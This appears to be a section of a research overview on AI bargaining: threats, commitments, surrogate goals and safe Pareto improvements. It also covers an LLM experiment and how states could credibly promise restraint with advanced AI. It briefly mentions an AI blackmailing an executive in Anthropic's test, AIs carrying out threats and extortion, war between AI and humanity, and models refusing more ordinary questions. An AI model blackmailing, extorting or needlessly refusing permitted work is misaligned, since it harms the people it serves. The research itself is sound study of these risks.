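Kokotajlo argues that even if people seldom fight ruinous battles over threats, AIs might. People can't bind themselves at will, but an AI might do so by changing its own code, and might find it easier to prove that it has. This is a reason to worry more about future systems than present ones, though Kokotajlo wasn't certain that the problem was a big one.

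Transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible, but it can also prevent some of them. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that a country watching another closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished.

AIs may prefer to stay rigid rather than make conditional commitments, even when such commitments could help them avoid conflict. Two AIs that each want 60 per cent of some resource, for example, could promise to back down if their demands clashed. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that each would then have a reason to demand more, knowing that the other would back down.

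### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a framework for studying these choices. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Each eventually adopts a program, which is a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. The program can depend on the other agent's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would eventually accept this. Otherwise, it would insist on at least half and fight if they disagree.

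The model divides events at a time T, when both agents first know which program the other has committed to. Before T, each agent can do three kinds of thing:

- **Commit itself, fully or in part.** Alice might rule out ever accepting less than 50 per cent, or hand her later decisions to a successor, without settling on a whole program.
- **Open or close a channel of information.** Alice can choose whether to learn what Bob has committed to.
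- **Prepare.** She can think further, or develop better ways to make and verify commitments.

After T, the agents report their demands and their policies for what to do if those demands are incompatible. If Alice demands 50 per cent and Bob demands 50 per cent or less, they divide the resource. If Bob demands 70 per cent, each follows its policy. DiGiovanni calls these "outside option" policies, but they can include starting a conflict as well as walking away, so they may contain threats.

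Refusing to learn what the other side has committed to can be a defence against threats. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she has. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, which makes sense only if he expects her to learn of it and adjust. If she refuses to look, she shows him that he can't influence her. But Bob can also refuse to look, and then neither knows what the other has committed to.

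The model describes the agents' choices but doesn't predict how often bargaining will fail. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither side has private information and that only two agents interact, which leaves out reputation. The model also omits the decisions of the people who build the agents. Unlike much of standard game theory, it doesn't assume that the agents have correctly guessed each other's strategies. That seems wise, because an agent may have good reason to stay ignorant until it has committed. Separating an agent's demands from its plans for a failed negotiation is also useful, because the agents may be able to agree on less destructive plans even if they can't agree on a split.

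### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that threats target something harmless to its principal, the person or company it serves. In Baumann's example, an agent comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can threaten to make the sphere instead.

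For the company facing the $100 advert campaign, the idea works as follows:

1. The company makes its agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on the adverts. The agent treats either as a loss of $500.
2. The rival learns this and can verify it. It can now threaten to burn $100, which costs it the same as the adverts and is just as likely to work.
3. If the agent gives in, the company leaves the market, as it would have done before.
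4. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out its threat, the rival has burned its own money and the company has lost nothing.

Suppose the agent refuses one threat in five, and the rival carries out every threat that the agent refuses.

| Average per threat | Threat to run adverts | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's gain | 220 | 220 |
| Company's loss from giving in | 240 | 240 |
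| Company's loss from threats carried out | 100 | 0 |
| Company's total loss | 340 | 240 |

The company is $100 better off and the rival is no worse off, so the rival has no reason to punish the company for adopting the goal. The company also doesn't need to work out how strong its bargaining position is, as it would if it offered the rival money to go away.

The two threats are equally good for the rival, so it might still choose the adverts. The company could make burning slightly more attractive by having its agent respond to a threat to burn $95 as it would to a threat of the full advert campaign. But it mustn't make surrogate threats too cheap. If a threat to burn $20 got the same response, the rival would profit from threatening a target that gave in only 7 per cent of the time, and would probably make more threats.

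The goal also shouldn't distract the agent from its work. An agent that hated all burning of money might spend the company's funds campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. Baumann suggests making the goal about something that rarely happens, or having it apply only when somebody makes a threat. It also helps if the goal comes in degrees, so that a rival that wants to raise the stakes can threaten to burn more money instead of adding the adverts to its threat.

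### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way parties bargain that does this no matter what strategies they would otherwise have used. Surrogate goals are at least approximately an example. The parties don't have to agree about what is fair, or even about what would have happened without the change.

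*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The players could agree to toss a coin for who swerves, for an average payoff of 3 each. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 by daring, so neither will agree to the coin toss. They should both accept the following change instead.

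| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. A choice that was better than another is still better, so the players have no reason to play differently. Whatever they choose, neither player does worse than before.

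The extra value comes from an action the second player would never take voluntarily, which is to concede and get nothing while the first player gets 8. Under the agreement, each player writes down "dare" or "swerve", and these choices determine what they actually do. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays back 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of the original crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. The average payoff from the draw is −2. The agreement keeps some risk of disaster so that the players' incentives stay the same.

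*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes another method, called renegotiation, that AI systems might use if they can read each other's programs. Each side submits a default program and a rule for improving on the result if the defaults clash. If both rules select the same improvement, the programs adopt it. Otherwise they follow their defaults. Suppose a supplier and a shop could make 100 together, but the supplier demands 65, the shop demands 60, and both have threats ready. Under their renegotiation rules, both sides might walk away without carrying out the threats if their demands clash. The supplier would then get 10 instead of −5, and the shop 30 instead of −4, without either lowering its demand.

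In another example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. With renegotiation, the assistants can fall back on the third slot, which gives each principal what it would have got by conceding. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side expects to do at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate this far, under assumptions that include the other side not punishing it for being willing. They also show that nothing better than this fallback is guaranteed, so the parties may still miss better deals.

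These schemes create a moral hazard, because each side may demand more if a failed negotiation does less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to join only if joining doesn't encourage the others to raise their demands, but it hasn't settled how to define or check that condition.

The company with a surrogate goal faces a strong temptation of this kind. Once the rival threatens only to burn money, the company would do best if its agent always refused, because refusing costs it nothing and giving in costs $300. But if the agent refused nine threats in ten, the rival would lose $60 on each and might go back to threatening adverts. The surrogate goal therefore protects the company only as long as its agent keeps making concessions the company no longer needs to make.

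### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could behave this way. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. The scenarios also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

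In early trials, some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial because a model that always refuses treats both threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour before adding the surrogate goal.

They then compared four methods:

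- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer a threat to burn money as it would answer the ordinary threat.
- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the threat as the ordinary one, and then it responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
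- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Oesterheld and colleagues mainly measured how closely a model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat matched its original chance of giving in to the ordinary threat, estimating each chance from 20 responses. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, followed closely by the three-step method, while simple prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning worked better with a model's own answers to ordinary threats than with answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

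They also tested for side effects in 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour in these by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Simple prompting changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned in writing first and by more than 10 when it didn't. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. Prompting also lowered some models' scores on tests of general ability. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected.

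The three-step method has few side effects because it keeps the surrogate goal out of most of the model's decisions. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model answers the original question as if the goal didn't exist. If it finds one, the model that responds sees only the ordinary threat, so it can't refuse more often on the grounds that burning money is harmless. But the method depends on the earlier steps, and GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite threats so often that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

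These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may follow a plain instruction much better, which could change the ranking of the methods. The scenarios were simple: the model could only give in or refuse, and the text stated what the threat would cost. A real target might respond to adverts with adverts of its own, and it isn't obvious what the matching response to burned money would be. More importantly, the study had no live threatener, so it shows that a target's agent can treat the two threats alike, but not that a rival would notice this and switch threats.

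### Why a threatener might not switch

The rival will switch only if it believes the agent cares about the burning. Companies could make the goal easier to believe by building it in from the start and letting others inspect the agent. Announcing it later is harder, because an agent that already has the goal has a reason to keep it secret to avoid threats against it. The agent might also protect its surrogate goal with another, and so on. The Effective Altruism Foundation warns that if each new goal has to be a little easier to threaten than the last, the agent could end up giving away much more than it would have with only one.

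A rival that doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, or never hears of it, will threaten to run the adverts. The agent then responds as it always would have, so the company is no worse off than before. This is an advantage of having the agent treat both threats alike. Making the agent tougher against real threats, to push rivals towards the surrogate, would be risky with any rival that hadn't understood the arrangement.

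Costs may also be hard to compare. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that a threatener may have private information about what each threat would cost to carry out. A rival that owns a newspaper might pay only $60 for the adverts, and would then have no reason to burn $100 instead.

Threateners who want to do the harm are a harder problem. Surrogate goals work best against what Elhauge calls contrived threats, where the threatener would gain nothing from carrying out the act. If the adverts would win customers for the rival, burning money is a poor substitute. Surrogate goals would probably also offer little protection in contests like Vending-Bench Arena, where harming a competitor can help an agent finish ahead of it, but burning money only leaves the agent further behind.

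Even when the rival switches, extortion still succeeds. The company loses an average of $240 per threat, and the rival can use what it gains to threaten others. Baumann accepts this and suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences. A company might adopt the surrogate goal first and a policy of refusing threats later, so that any punishment for the policy would also fall on the surrogate. Removing the harm could greatly help a target that faces catastrophic threats, even if it keeps making concessions, but it would help much less for a shop that mostly loses money by giving in.

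Surrogate goals are also designed for parties that act through an agent whose goals they can set. Kyle Johnson, the fictional executive in Anthropic's blackmail test, had to answer Alex himself and couldn't decide to care about something other than his marriage.

### When the strong need to promise restraint

A much stronger party may also want the weaker one to feel safe, because a frightened opponent may attack while it still can. This problem arises in Goldstein's model of war between AI and humanity, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a version of it between countries. Patell and Guest suppose that the United States is about to develop AI powerful enough to dominate its adversaries permanently. It isn't clear that this is possible, but an adversary that thought it was might start a preventive war. The United States would then benefit from a credible promise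 not to threaten other countries' survival.

The promise is hard to guarantee because it must hold after the balance of power has changed. A penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The country's intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and power may change the people who hold it. An adversary may therefore trust the current government but still fear a later one.

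Ordinary signals of good intentions don't help an adversary tell a restrained government from an aggressive one, because both would send them. Suppose domination would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, while a preventive war would leave either of them with −200. If spending 50 to demonstrate good intentions prevents the war, a restrained government ends up with −50, which is better than −200. But an aggressive government ends up with 950, so it has even more reason to spend the money.

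A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle, because it changes what the government will want to do later. In this example, the penalty would have to be at least 1,000, and damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated all the others would have less to fear from their disapproval.

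Patell and Guest therefore consider larger penalties, such as placing assets with a third party that would keep them if the United States broke its word. If the assets went back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then. One solution is to house a large number of AI chips abroad, where the United States could use them remotely but the host country could seize or destroy them. Deciding how many chips were enough would still be difficult, as would stopping a dominant power from taking them back by force.

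The United States could also try to make domination impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. But developers can't reliably control what their models will refuse. Adversaries would also need to verify that the known systems worked as promised and that no secret ones existed. AI that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction.

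Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it hard to promise restraint credibly to an adversary that was certain of being dominated. They are more hopeful about adversaries that doubt whether a dominating advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain one or whether it would use one. Suppose an adversary would lose 200 from a preventive war and 1,000 from being dominated. It would attack only if it put the chance of domination above 20 per cent. Measures that lowered its estimate from 25 to 15 per cent would be enough to prevent an attack, even though they fell far short of guaranteeing restraint. They might be needed only until the adversary caught up. Requiring Congress to approve first strikes, or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for AI models, could help lower the estimate.

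Getting better at making promises can also invite threats. If the United States could bind itself convincingly, adversaries could demand commitments from it, and might threaten war to get ones that went well beyond respecting their sovereignty. Patell and Guest suggest concentrating on methods that work only for reasonable promises, but they leave open which demands are reasonable.
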